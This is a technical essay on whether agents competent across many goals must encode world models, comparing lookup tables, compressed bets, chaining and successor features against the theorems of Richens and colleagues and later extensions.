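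Two actions are equally good at the borders between the regions, and polynomials describe these borders. Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*, proved a limit on how many patterns of plus and minus signs a set of polynomials can take. *Coin Flipping in Dynamic Programming is Almost Useless* (2020) gives this limit as (4emd/n)ⁿ for m polynomials of degree at most d in n variables, where m is at least n and e is about 2.718. The number of variables matters most because it is in the exponent.

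We derive the following application to tables from Warren's theorem, which is not about policies. The application is not a published result, and the derivation assumes discounted reward.

1. The variables are the free transition probabilities, so n = D = SA(S − 1).
2. For each goal, each of the A^S possible tables and each pair of state and action, consider whether taking that action once and then following the table is better than following the table from the start. A table is optimal exactly when no such change is an improvement, so the answers determine all K optimal tables.
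3. The value of following a table is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, and the denominator is always positive. Multiplying through by it turns each comparison into the sign of one polynomial, of degree at most S. (*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) analyses the same kind of ratio as the policy varies instead of the environment.)
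4. There are at most K × A^S × SA polynomials. Putting this number and the degree S into Warren's formula and taking the logarithm gives the limit.

K policy tables therefore carry at most

D [log₂ K + S log₂ A + log₂(4eS/(S − 1))] bits

about the environment, whatever the prior. The formula leaves out environments with exact ties, which have no volume. Including them replaces the 4 with an 8, which adds one bit for each free probability.

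Explicit tables grow in proportion to K, but this limit grows only with the logarithm of K. The table below compares the two for 20 states and five actions, where D = 1,900.

| Goals | Explicit policy tables, bits | Most they can carry about the environment, bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4,600 | 108,000 |
| 2,500 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| 10,000 | 464,000 | 120,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 46,400,000 | 133,000 |

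Beyond about 2,500 goals, the explicit tables must be redundant. They probably become redundant much earlier, because the limit is loose. At 2,500 goals, it allows as many bits as a model that stores each free probability to 61 bits, whereas the 8-bit model broke even at 327 tables. For 100 goals, the limit is larger than the tables themselves, so it doesn't show whether they are redundant.

In larger dense environments, S log₂ A is much greater than the other two terms in the brackets, so the tables must become redundant at little more than D goals. With 1,000 states and five actions, that is about 5 million goals. A family with one goal per state has only 1,000, so the limit does not rule out that its tables can hardly be compressed. Buhrman and colleagues similarly found that shortest-route tables for almost all networks can be compressed very little when names and link numbers are fixed.

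Structure again lowers the limit. If the observer knows which two states can follow each state-action pair, only 100 of the 1,900 probabilities remain unknown, and by the same argument the tables must be redundant beyond about 130 goals. Deterministic environments can be counted directly, without polynomials. There are only S^(SA) of them, so any number of tables together can carry at most SA log₂ S = 432 bits of information, and ten tables already take more than that to store. Many of the goals in the theorem of Richens and colleagues also overlap because they test the same transition probability against different thresholds.

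### The smallest possible lookup table

The limits so far apply to any description of the tables, including a planner with a model. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood calculated how short a program can be if it must keep an entry for every input. The table has m cells, counting inputs and outputs, and each cell holds a codeword that stands for a string. Frequent strings should have short codewords, but the program must be able to tell where each codeword ends, which is possible only if the sum of 2^(−length) over all distinct codewords is at most one. The best length for a string that appears in nᵢ cells is then log₂(m/nᵢ), and the smallest table has Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) bits. This is m times the entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the string in a cell.

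Harwood's example is a black box that is known to contain a program of one million bits and seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string it receives. If all the inputs and outputs in the test are different, each codeword takes log₂ m bits, and a table with about 63,000 cells would fill the program. After about 31,500 correct answers, the box can't be using a lookup table of this kind. The true number is lower because the calculation leaves out the programs that search the table and translate the codewords. Harwood recommends choosing inputs with many different outputs, since repeated outputs take less space to store in a table.

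Harwood's formula overstates the minimum size of policy tables because it includes the storage of inputs. The 2,500 tables with 20 states and five actions have 50,000 entries. If all five actions are equally common, the formula gives about 16.6 bits for each input (a goal and a state) and 3.3 bits for each output, or almost a million bits in total. But if the entries are in a fixed order, by goal and then by state, the program can find each one by its position and doesn't need to store any inputs. The collection then takes 2.32 bits per entry, or 116,000 bits. An observer relying on Harwood's formula would conclude that a 200,000-bit program couldn't be a lookup table, even though a list of all the actions would fit in it.

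A table need not store its inputs, even when they come in no convenient order. A static function is a data structure that returns the right value for every input in a given set and an arbitrary value for anything else. *Consensus for Compressed Static Functions* (2026) explains that this freedom lets its size depend only on the values. *Learned Static Function Data Structures* (Hermann, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) builds on a version in which each input selects some of the stored bits through a hash function, a fixed rule that scrambles the input into a seemingly random pattern. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. Building the structure requires solving a system of equations, one for each input, to find stored bits that give the right answers. Storing n one-bit answers takes little more than n bits.

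If some values are more common than others, compression can reduce the size further. In an example from Hermann and colleagues, each web address has one of three labels, which apply to 95%, 4% and 1% of addresses. Storing the labels can take as little as 0.32 bits per address, compared with 1.58 if all three were equally common. When the values follow no pattern, storing n entries with A possible values takes at least n log₂ A bits on average, whatever the method.

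### What counts as a table

Harwood counted something as a lookup table if one can point to the row for a particular input. A static function fails this test because each stored bit helps determine the answers for many inputs. But it takes as much space as a list of the answers, and it gives arbitrary answers for inputs it wasn't built for. For questions about storage, the number of bits per case is therefore a better guide than whether each case has a visible row.

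Readers who commented on Harwood's post suggested other programs that are hard to classify. One described a program that can check whether an answer is right but can find one only by trying every possibility. Harwood replied that to check the answer, the program must already have calculated it. But the reader meant something more like solving an equation by trying numbers until one fits, where checking a number doesn't require knowing the solution. This resembles a simple planner, which tries many sequences of actions in its model and keeps the best. Such a program has no row for each case, and its length doesn't depend on the number of cases.

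The same reader proposed a program that divides the input by some number and looks up the remainder in a table. Another reader suggested using a hash function for the first step. Harwood accepted that such hybrids exist, but argued that they differ from pure tables because many inputs share a row. Harwood gave the example of a function that squares the remainder of a number after division by ten. A program that computes the remainder and looks up its square in a ten-row table works for every whole number, so its first step must have captured something important about the function.

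Hybrids weaken the test, however. A program that can merge inputs needs only one row for each distinct output, and Harwood agreed that this number is the limit to use when ruling out tables in every part of the program. For an agent with five actions, the limit is five rows, which is too low to rule out any table. The robot's rule of going clockwise towards higher numbers is such a hybrid, since it compares two numbers and then looks up the result in a two-row table. By Harwood's standard it computes the policy, but it still contains no transition probabilities.

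The reader who regarded functions as compressed tables also doubted that distinguishing the two was useful. In this reader's view, almost all real programs mix tables with algorithms, and the choice of algorithm matters much more than whether a program uses a table. Harwood conceded that a table covering every possible input differs little from any other way of computing the function. The difference matters when there are more possible inputs than the program has room for, because a finite table must then fail on some input that a program computing the function would handle correctly. Harwood's examples were people, who don't store a response to every possible sensation, and language models, which can receive more different sentences than they could store.

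Hermann and colleagues combined a small machine-learning model with a static function and measured how much space this saves. The model predicts the probability of each possible value for a given input, and the static function stores the corrections. If the model gives the true value a probability of p, the correction ideally takes log₂(1/p) bits, so confident and correct predictions need almost no storage. For web addresses labelled as either phishing or good, with both labels about equally common, the combination took 0.053 bits per address. Any method that used only the label frequencies would have needed at least 0.99 bits. They also suggest using it for chess endgame tables, which list the best move or the outcome for vast numbers of positions.

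An agent could store its policy tables in the same way. Suppose a rule of thumb picks the best of five actions 99% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other four. Each entry then takes about 0.1 bits instead of 2.32, so the 50,000 entries for 2,500 goals would take about 5,000 bits, plus the rule itself. The total still grows in proportion to the number of goals, but 23 times more slowly. A planner with a rounded model could replace the rule of thumb, and would need corrections only where rounding changed the chosen action.

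## What a table must hold to meet the goals in the world-model theorem

The goals so far have mostly been ordinary, such as reaching a room, and a table for one of them omits most of what a transition model contains. The theorem of Richens and colleagues relies on more artificial goals. A table that meets them must contain every transition probability to within some error, written in a much longer notation than usual.

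### The theorem

Richens and colleagues assume a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and never chooses at random. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to meet in order. Each sub-goal requires certain states or actions to occur now, at the next step or at some later time. A goal can also allow alternative sequences, so a maintenance robot might succeed either by completing a series of repairs or by finding an engineer. A goal's depth d is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

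The agent doesn't have to be optimal. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth d or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best agent achieves a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

Under these conditions, anyone who can look up the agent's choices can calculate an estimate of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

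√(2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 1/4, d = 101 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.065. Even at a failure rate of 90%, the error in the estimate of p is at most 0.19 at that depth and 0.02 at a depth of 10,001. For small failure rates and deep goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√d plus a term in 1/d.

### Bets on a sticky door

The proof turns each transition probability into a series of bets. For example, the robot's sticky door between rooms 1 and 4 opens on a quarter of all pushes. The robot must push it eight times from room 1. It meets the goal if its first action is "clockwise" and it then gets through at most k times, or if its first action is "anticlockwise" and it then gets through more than k times. The first action commits the robot to one of these outcomes in advance. Without that commitment, the goal would be trivial, since one of the two outcomes always happens.

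After each push, the robot has to get back to room 1. With no time limit, it always does eventually, so the only uncertainty is how often the door opens. To show that no other strategy does better, Richens and colleagues imagine an extra action that returns the agent directly to the required state, and find that its best chance of success stays the same. The number of times the door opens therefore follows the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries.

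| k | At most k successes in 8 | More than k successes in 8 | Better bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 90% | more |
| 1 | 37% | 63% | more |
| 2 | 68% | 32% | at most |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | at most |

For every higher k, "at most" is the better choice. The robot switches at k = 2, the median number of successes, and 2/8 is the door's true probability. An observer who knew nothing about the door could infer from this switch that p lies between about 0.20 and 0.32. With fifty pushes, the robot switches at k = 12, which gives an estimate of 0.24. The median number of successes in n tries always lies within one of np, so an observer can estimate p to within 1/n from where an optimal agent switches. Each try takes two sub-goals and the first action takes one, so a goal with n tries has depth 2n + 1, or 101 for fifty tries.

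Imperfect agents have less freedom than one might expect from their failure rate. With eight pushes, the most even bet is at k = 1, where choosing wrongly lowers the chance of success from 63% to 37%, a relative loss of 42%. Any robot with a failure rate below 42% must therefore place all its bets as an optimal robot would. With fifty pushes, the bets near the median are closer to even, so a wrong choice there lowers the chance of success by less. A robot with a failure rate of 50% can choose either way only at k = 11, 12 and 13.

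If a transition happens on fewer than about 1.4% of tries, it probably won't occur in fifty tries, so "at most" is the better bet at every k. An agent can therefore be optimal at this depth without distinguishing such transitions from impossible ones.

### Why one-step goals reveal so little

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents whose goals must be met at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal for all these goals, its choices don't narrow the range of possible values for any single transition probability. The proof uses environments where all actions have the same effect. Every choice is optimal there, so any table of choices fits, and the probability of moving from one given state to another could be anything from 0 to 1.

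A table for one-step goals can be large. With 20 states there are about a million sets of target states, and a table with an entry for each set in each state takes 6.1 megabytes for five actions. The entries only compare actions. If the table lists "clockwise" as the best way to be in room 2 next, then "clockwise" is at least as likely to lead there as "anticlockwise", but the table doesn't show how likely either is. The bets on the door supply this information because they compare a transition's probability with a numerical threshold instead of with another action's probability.

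### A model in tally marks

The theorem requires competence at every goal up to depth d. The number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with d, but the proof uses only a small fraction of them. According to Nayebi, the proof needs on the order of nAS² goals, or about n for each transition.

The example with 20 states and five actions has 1,900 free probabilities. With fifty tries, the table must hold a bet for each probability and each k from 0 to 49. It can skip k = 50 because "at most 50 out of 50" is certain. The right bet doesn't depend on where the agent starts, so the table of first actions has 1,900 × 50 = 95,000 one-bit entries, or about 12 kilobytes.

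For an optimal agent, the row for the sticky door has twelve "more" entries followed by 38 "at most" entries. Dividing the number of "more" entries by fifty gives the probability. A row that switches only once from "more" to "at most" can take only 51 forms, so it needs log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 bits, and all 1,900 rows together need about 10,800 bits. A dense transition model that rounded each free probability to the nearest fiftieth would need exactly as many bits.

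A program using the compressed rows looks up the number 12 and outputs "more" whenever k is less than 12. Compression has replaced the table's separate entries for each goal with a transition model and a one-line decision rule.

The next table shows how the two forms grow with the number of tries. The last column gives the limit on the error for an optimal agent.

| Tries | Goal depth | Explicit table, bits | Compressed rows, bits | Error below |
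| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 21 | 19,000 | 6,600 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 101 | 95,000 | 10,800 | 0.02 |
| 255 | 511 | 484,500 | 15,200 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 1,900,000 | 18,900 | 0.001 |

Estimates ten times as accurate take ten times as many tally marks, but only about 3.3 more bits per probability in the model. At 255 tries, the compressed rows take as many bits as the 8-bit dense model, while the explicit table takes 32 times as many. The difference is larger in a sparse environment because most rows contain no marks. If only five states can follow each state-action pair, a list of those states with their counts takes about 4,400 bits at fifty tries, while the explicit table still has 95,000 entries.

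After placing its bet, the agent must keep returning to the right state and taking the right action there. Twenty policy tables, one for each state it may have to return to, take 929 bits. Each table only has to give a route that eventually reaches its state, even if it isn't the shortest. The agent doesn't need to count its tries, because it acts the same way after each one and continuing after the last one does no harm. It only has to remember whether it has placed its bet, which takes one bit. If a goal required it to do something else after fifty tries, a six-bit counter would be enough.

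An agent that may act at random doesn't need the navigation tables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, includes a proof that after the first action the agent can wander at random without lowering its chance of success, because it will repeatedly reach the right state and take the right action there. The bets therefore contain all the information about the environment that these goals require.

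### What this means for the lookup-table objection

A table that meets the theorem's conditions is not a counterexample in the behavioural sense, however large it is. Even if a designer with unlimited storage added a row for every goal of depth 101, an observer could recover the model by reading only 95,000 entries. The robot's four policy tables contain much less than a model, but they don't meet the conditions because they have no entries for the bets.

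In the structural sense, the table of tally marks is a borderline case. If someone repairs the sticky door so that it opens on half of all pushes, two rows of bets change, one for each side of the door, and each goes from 12 marks to 25. Unlike the tables for reaching rooms, these rows can be corrected without new planning, so in this respect each row behaves like a stored probability. But the agent uses each row only for bets on that door. It can't combine its rows to find the quickest way to room 4, although a planner could work out the answer from them. Richens and colleagues don't claim that an agent uses the model it encodes, so their result allows for such an agent.

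The observer must also know that the agent is competent. If the rows had 25 marks but the door still opened on only a quarter of pushes, the same method would give an estimate of 1/2. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that does well by the standard of its own model, which may be inaccurate. The method then recovers the agent's model instead of the true probabilities. The method can also miss knowledge that an agent fails to act on, for example because it plans badly.

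### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each state-action pair had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents per length. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its walk and planned with them. The extraction program had access only to the agents' choices, not to these estimates. Its bets, simpler than those in the proof, offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table below gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities for some of the depths and walks.

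| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely on some goals at every depth and every walk length. The theorem depends on the worst failure rate, so it guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the program still recovered fairly accurate models.

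For a given agent, goals deeper than about 100 hardly improved the estimates, probably because the agent's own knowledge limited their accuracy. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, its observed frequency in 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error in the last column.

Depth mattered more in comparisons between agents. For each agent, the researchers found the greatest depth at which its average failure rate was at most 4%. The error fell roughly as the inverse square root of this depth, the same rate as in the theorem's general bound. Agents that could handle goals four times as deep therefore had about half the error.

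All these agents had explicit models by design. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from behaviour alone, even when the agent is unreliable. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would come to encode one.

### Agents that are good only on average

Nayebi's version of the theorem limits only the average failure rate over all the bets. In this version, the observer adds up the agent's probabilities of betting "more" at each threshold, subtracts one half from the total, and divides the result by the number of tries. This is like counting tally marks, except that a mark can now be a fraction.

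The proof works because wrong bets greatly reduce an agent's success when the odds are uneven. If one side wins 75% of the time, choosing the other gives up two thirds of the attainable success. An agent whose average loss is 2% can therefore choose the wrong side, at odds at least this uneven, in no more than 3% of its choices, averaged over all the bets. With 75% as the cut-off, the average error of the estimates is at most about 1.7/√n plus 1.5 times the average loss, apart from a term of order 1/n.

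However, averaging weakens the theorem in large environments. An agent that always bets "at most" needs no table. It loses only at thresholds below the median, and a short calculation gives an average loss below the average transition probability, which is 1/S. The loss is below 5% with 20 states and below 0.1% with 1,000. An observer who counted this agent's tally marks would conclude that every transition is impossible. The average error of that conclusion is also only 1/S, which is consistent with Nayebi's bound. The average loss would have to be well below 1/S to force the agent to store much about the environment.

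An agent can also avoid storage by choosing at random. If it tosses a coin for every bet, it wins half of them, which is at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore extends the original theorem to random policies only for failure rates below one half. The error bound is also larger for these policies. With fifty tries at the sticky door and a failure rate of 0.1, it is about 0.11, compared with 0.065 for an agent that never chooses at random.

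Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the theorem's formal language, "more than 12 successes in 50" is a list of every order in which the successes and failures could occur. The two sides of that bet together list 2⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁵. The simpler goals have only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures, as in the experiment. For instance, the robot might have to choose between getting through the sticky door on its only push and failing m times in a row. The first has a probability of 0.25 and the second 0.75ᵐ, so the robot switches to the first at m = 5. An observer can then infer that p lies between 0.245 and 0.276. If n is the longest run and a non-random agent's failure rate is below one half, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n. This is faster than the general 1/√n bound but slightly slower than the 1/n that the original bets achieve with an optimal agent.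 The number of goals needed for each transition still grows in proportion to n, so an explicit table of these bets also grows much faster than the model it encodes.

### Agents that see only part of the state

Cifuentes's extension to agents that see only part of the state holds even if all states look the same, because wandering at random is good enough for these goals. The robot doesn't need to know which room it is in, only how often the door opens, and it may achieve a goal without noticing. But the result holds only because the goals refer to the true rooms. If they referred to what the robot observes, and all rooms looked alike, the best policy wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, so a table could omit them. Cifuentes adds that penalizing slowness might also make the result false.

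Nayebi instead uses goals that require the agent to predict whether a given sequence of actions will lead to certain observations. Yes-or-no bets are not enough to recover these probabilities, because two environments can have the same best bet in every case but different probabilities. Letting the agent choose between betting on the prediction and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning solves this. With several lotteries, the fraction it turns down estimates the probability, which again works like a row of tally marks. If an agent chooses perfectly between the prediction and each of ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a model of the observations when the environment can be reset.

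Limited observation also increases what the agent must remember. Nayebi considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with high confidence. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories places the same bet after both, so it does badly after at least one. A table indexed only by the latest observation has this problem, so the table must also use earlier history to give the two cases separate rows. The agent loses nothing by ignoring differences between histories that the goals don't test.

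### Models in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question in *World Models in Pieces* whether any realistic agent meets the original conditions at great depths. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some goal on which it does worse. This can happen when a goal repeats a sub-goal many times. An agent that completes one sub-goal 99% as often as the best agent will complete a hundred in a row only 37% as often.

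Limited storage has a similar effect. Suppose an agent's stored probability for the sticky door is off by 0.002, the largest rounding error with 8 bits. This error hardly matters over fifty tries, but over about 47,000 it can lead the agent to choose a bet that wins 16% of the time over one that wins 84%. For any fixed number of bits per probability, the agent will choose badly on some bets beyond a certain depth. The original theorem is consistent with this, because it requires competence only up to a chosen depth.

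Lu and colleagues therefore certify transitions one at a time. Their bets offer a choice between exactly r successes in n tries and exactly r + 1. An optimal agent prefers the larger number whenever p is greater than (r + 1)/(n + 1), so the switch places p in one of n + 1 equal intervals. Taking the midpoint gives an error of at most 1/(2(n + 1)), or about 0.01 for fifty tries. For agents with a failure rate below one half, the bound is

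1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

The second term doesn't shrink as n grows. For the sticky door and a failure rate of 0.1, this bound is better than the original up to about 300 tries and worse beyond that.

The procedure certifies a transition only if its true probability is consistent with the agent's choices. Whoever runs it must already know that probability, or have a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data. The procedure can therefore be used to audit an agent, but not to discover an unknown environment. Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't replace this outside knowledge. If an agent does badly on a set of goals, they can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be competent.

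In an environment with 20 states and five actions, the error on certified transitions fell as the number of tries increased, while the error on uncertified ones stayed high. Some of this difference is built in because the filter uses the true probabilities. The researchers then used a maze with 625 states to test whether certification predicts success at longer tasks. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a near-optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

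An agent with limited duties may therefore need only part of a model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that agents that achieve certain general-purpose intentions must have a partial model. Each transition that the goals test adds n entries to the explicit table and log₂(n + 1) bits to its compressed form. If the goals with fifty tries cover only 40 of the 1,900 transitions, the explicit table has 2,000 entries, and the same information fits in about 230 bits.

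## Composite goals and storage shared between goals

The bets on the sticky door are a tiny part of the goal family in Richens and colleagues' theorem. An agent with a separate table for each of those goals would need an impossible amount of storage. But one table can serve many goals, so the number of goals doesn't by itself determine how much an agent must store.

### How fast composite goals multiply

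An environment with S states has S goals of reaching a single state, 2^S sets of target states, and S^d lists of d states to visit in order. Richens and colleagues use a richer goal language, in which a simple goal names a set of state-action pairs, one of which must occur now, next or eventually. With A actions, there are 3 × 2^(SA) simple goals, or about 4 × 10³⁰ for 20 states and five actions, and (3 × 2^(SA))^d sequences of d simple goals.

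An either-or goal is a set of acceptable sequences, so the number of ways to write one is 2 to the power of the number of sequences. Many of these are duplicates. For example, "eventually be in room 1, or eventually be in room 2" is the same as the simple goal of eventually being in one of the two rooms. Merging the duplicates leaves at most 5^(SA) goals of depth one, because each state-action pair can be treated in only five ways. It can count whenever it occurs, only now, only at the next step, at both of those times, or never.

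The number of deeper goals grows much faster, even when duplicates are excluded. A sequence can prescribe exactly which state-action pair must occur at each of d steps, and there are (SA)^d such sequences. Any set of these sequences is an either-or goal, so there are at least 2^((SA)^d) different goals of depth d. With 100 state-action pairs and a depth of two, specifying one of these goals takes 10,000 bits.

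The table below shows the storage needed if every goal has its own 46-bit policy table for each of its stages.

| Goal family | Number of goals | With 20 states and 5 actions | Explicit policy tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach one state | S | 20 | 116 bytes |
| Reach any state in a set | 2^S | 1 million | 6 megabytes |
| Visit 5 states in order | S⁵ | 3.2 million | 93 megabytes |
| Visit 10 states in order | S¹⁰ | 10¹³ | 590 terabytes |
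| One simple goal | 3 × 2^(SA) | 4 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ bytes |
| Two simple goals in order | 9 × 2^(2SA) | 10⁶¹ | 2 × 10⁶² bytes |
| Either-or goals of depth two | at least 2^((SA)²) | 10³⁰¹⁰ | over 10³⁰¹¹ bytes |

The dense transition model takes 1.9 kilobytes for every row. A planner needs more scratch memory for composite goals because it has to plan over combinations of state and stage, but it can clear that memory before the next goal.

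### Chaining tables together

These figures count separate storage for every goal, but goals that are lists of states to visit can share tables. An agent can handle every such list with one table per destination and a counter for its place in the list. It follows the table for the first state until it arrives, then switches to the table for the second, and so on. With 20 states, the tables take 929 bits, and the counter adds four bits for lists of ten states. Together they replace 590 terabytes of explicit tables.

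Richens and colleagues prove that suitable tables exist whenever the agent can get from any state to any other. They work backwards from the destination, starting with the states where some action may lead straight to it. They then add the states where some action may lead to one of those, and continue until every state has an action. If an action leads somewhere else, the agent continues from the state it reaches. Every attempt has some chance of success and the number of attempts is unlimited, so the agent arrives with probability 1.

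Chaining can also minimize the average number of steps. Each leg ends in one known state, so taking the fastest route on one leg never affects the next.

Building tables that simply reach each goal requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. An agent can therefore succeed at exponentially many such goals without storing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes's proof implies that it could even wander at random and store nothing. An agent that succeeds at a large family of these goals therefore doesn't have to contain a model.

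Chaining fails when the agent has to compare probabilities. Suppose the robot is in room 1 and must reach room 4 within two steps. Its table for room 4 lists "clockwise", which takes three steps and always misses the deadline, even though pushing twice at the sticky door would succeed 44% of the time. The robot could store a separate table for each number of steps remaining, but with 20 states and deadlines of up to fifty steps, those tables take 46,000 bits, three times as many as the dense model. If one deadline covers a list of states, even these tables may not be enough, because the time the robot can spend on the first leg depends on how long the later ones might take.

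When a goal includes reaching any state in a set, a single table for reaching that set may not suit every goal that uses it. If the robot only has to reach some state in the set eventually, it can pick any member and use the table for that destination. But suppose it is in room 2 and must go to an odd-numbered room, then be in room 4 one step later. Going to room 3 guarantees success, while going to room 1 leaves a 25% chance. If the robot must instead be in room 1 one step after reaching an odd-numbered room, going to room 3 makes success impossible, while going to room 1 gives a 75% chance, because the robot can push at the sticky door and will still be there 75% of the time.

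The bets in the world-model theorem are either-or goals. Chaining fails for them too, because destination tables don't show which side to bet on.

### From a reward to a policy

Much of the research on sharing storage concerns reward functions, which assign a number to each state, instead of goals that an agent either meets or fails. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) define a zero-shot agent as one that can act well for any reward function in its environment without further learning or planning. They remark that this is easy if practicality doesn't matter, since a designer could list every reward function up to some precision and store the best policy for each. With an 8-bit reward for each of 20 states, the list would have 2¹⁶⁰ entries, or about 10⁴⁸.

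There are far fewer policies than reward functions. For discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, some policy table without memory is always optimal, and there are only A^S such tables for S states and A actions. With 20 states and five actions that is 95 trillion tables, so on average at least 10³⁴ reward functions share each one.

Sharing policies in this way saves no storage by itself, because the agent must also store which policy goes with which reward. A pointer to one of A^S policies takes S log₂ A bits, as many as the policy table it points to. If only 1,000 policies are needed, each pointer takes ten bits instead of 46, but the list of pointers still grows with the number of rewards. To avoid this growth, the agent has to calculate the right policy from the reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that, in a naive design, searching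 the stored policies for the optimal one may take a lot of computation.

Touati and colleagues argue that a practical method must use the relationships between policies, since learning to go from a to c is related to learning to go from a to b and from b to c. Chaining is one way to do this for lists of states. For rewards, the main methods store predictions of which states the agent will visit.

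### Successor representations

The successor representation, introduced by Peter Dayan in 1993, lists how often an agent will visit each state if it takes a given action and then follows a fixed policy. It discounts later visits by a factor γ per step.

Suppose the robot goes clockwise from rooms 1, 2 and 3 and anticlockwise from room 4, and γ is 1/2. Starting from room 1, it visits rooms 2, 3 and 4 in order, and then alternates between rooms 3 and 4. The discounted numbers of visits are 1 for room 2, 2/3 for room 3 and 1/3 for room 4. If each arrival in room 3 earns 3 and each arrival in room 4 earns 6, the policy is worth 3 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3 = 4. When the rewards change, the robot only has to repeat this sum with the new rewards.

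The successor representation of one policy has S numbers for each state-action pair. Since they must add up to 1/(1 − γ), only S − 1 of them are free, as in a dense transition model. The representation and the model also contain the same information. The discounted visits after an action equal the probabilities of the next states plus γ times the visits that follow from those states. If the policy and γ are known, this gives a set of linear equations with exactly one solution for the transition probabilities.

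An agent with one exact successor representation therefore contains a world model in the behavioural sense, stored in a different format. This format is wasteful in sparse environments, because an agent may eventually visit many states that it can't reach in one step. In the deterministic example with 20 states, the successor representation takes about 15,200 bits, while a list of where each action leads takes 432. The extra storage lets the agent evaluate the policy that the representation describes for any reward without planning, though finding a better policy takes more work.

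### Successor features and generalized policy improvement

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) reduces the storage by restricting the rewards. The paper describes each transition by f features, such as whether the agent picks up a certain kind of object, and writes the reward as a weighted sum of the features. A task is then a list of f weights, w. For each policy, the agent stores ψ(s, a), the expected discounted total of each feature, instead of the visits to every state. The value of an action is the weighted sum ψ(s, a) · w.

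These successor features take SAfb bits per policy, the same as f Q-tables. With 20 states, five actions, three features and 8-bit numbers, that is 2,400 bits. Storing them for one policy takes much less space than the dense model, but storing them for seven takes more.

For a new task, the agent could use whichever stored policy has the highest value. Barreto and colleagues do better with a rule called generalized policy improvement. In each state s, the agent picks the action a for which

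maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

is highest, where i runs over the stored policies. If the stored values are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as that of every stored policy, and it can be better than all of them.

Suppose the robot has stored only "always clockwise" and "always anticlockwise", and every arrival in room 2 now earns a point. Either policy sends it round the ring, through the sticky door, and earns a point every seven steps on average. Generalized policy improvement picks "clockwise" in room 1 and "anticlockwise" in room 3, so the robot turns back each time it leaves room 2 and earns a point every two steps, which is the best any policy could do.

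How many policies the agent should store depends on how much loss is acceptable. If it has stored optimal policies for tasks with weights wⱼ, Barreto and colleagues prove that its loss on a new task w is at most

(2 / (1 − γ)) × (φmax × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε).

Here ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the new weights and those of a stored task, φmax is the largest norm of the feature vector, and ε is the largest error in the values the agent calculates. The agent is therefore guaranteed to do well on tasks close to one it has already solved. If the stored policies cover the whole space of tasks, the guarantee extends to every task.

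Covering that space can take many policies. For three weights between −1 and 1, a simple grid needs 729 stored tasks to put every possible task within a distance of 0.2 of a stored one, and 5,832 for a distance of 0.1. With f features, halving the distance multiplies the number of policies by 2^f, which is eight here. The finer grid's successor features would take 1.75 megabytes, about 900 times as much as the dense model. With γ = 0.9 and φmax = 1, they would keep the loss to at most 2, when the total reward can't exceed about 17. This bound covers the worst case, so far fewer policies may be enough in practice.

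Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 250 navigation tasks in a building with four rooms. The agent had to collect objects of three kinds, whose values changed from task to task. It stored a new set of successor features whenever the task changed, so its storage grew with the number of tasks. On average, the method earned more than twice as much reward as an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. To limit storage, the researchers suggest adding a policy only when the new task is far enough from all the stored tasks, or replacing the closest stored policy when memory is full. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features.

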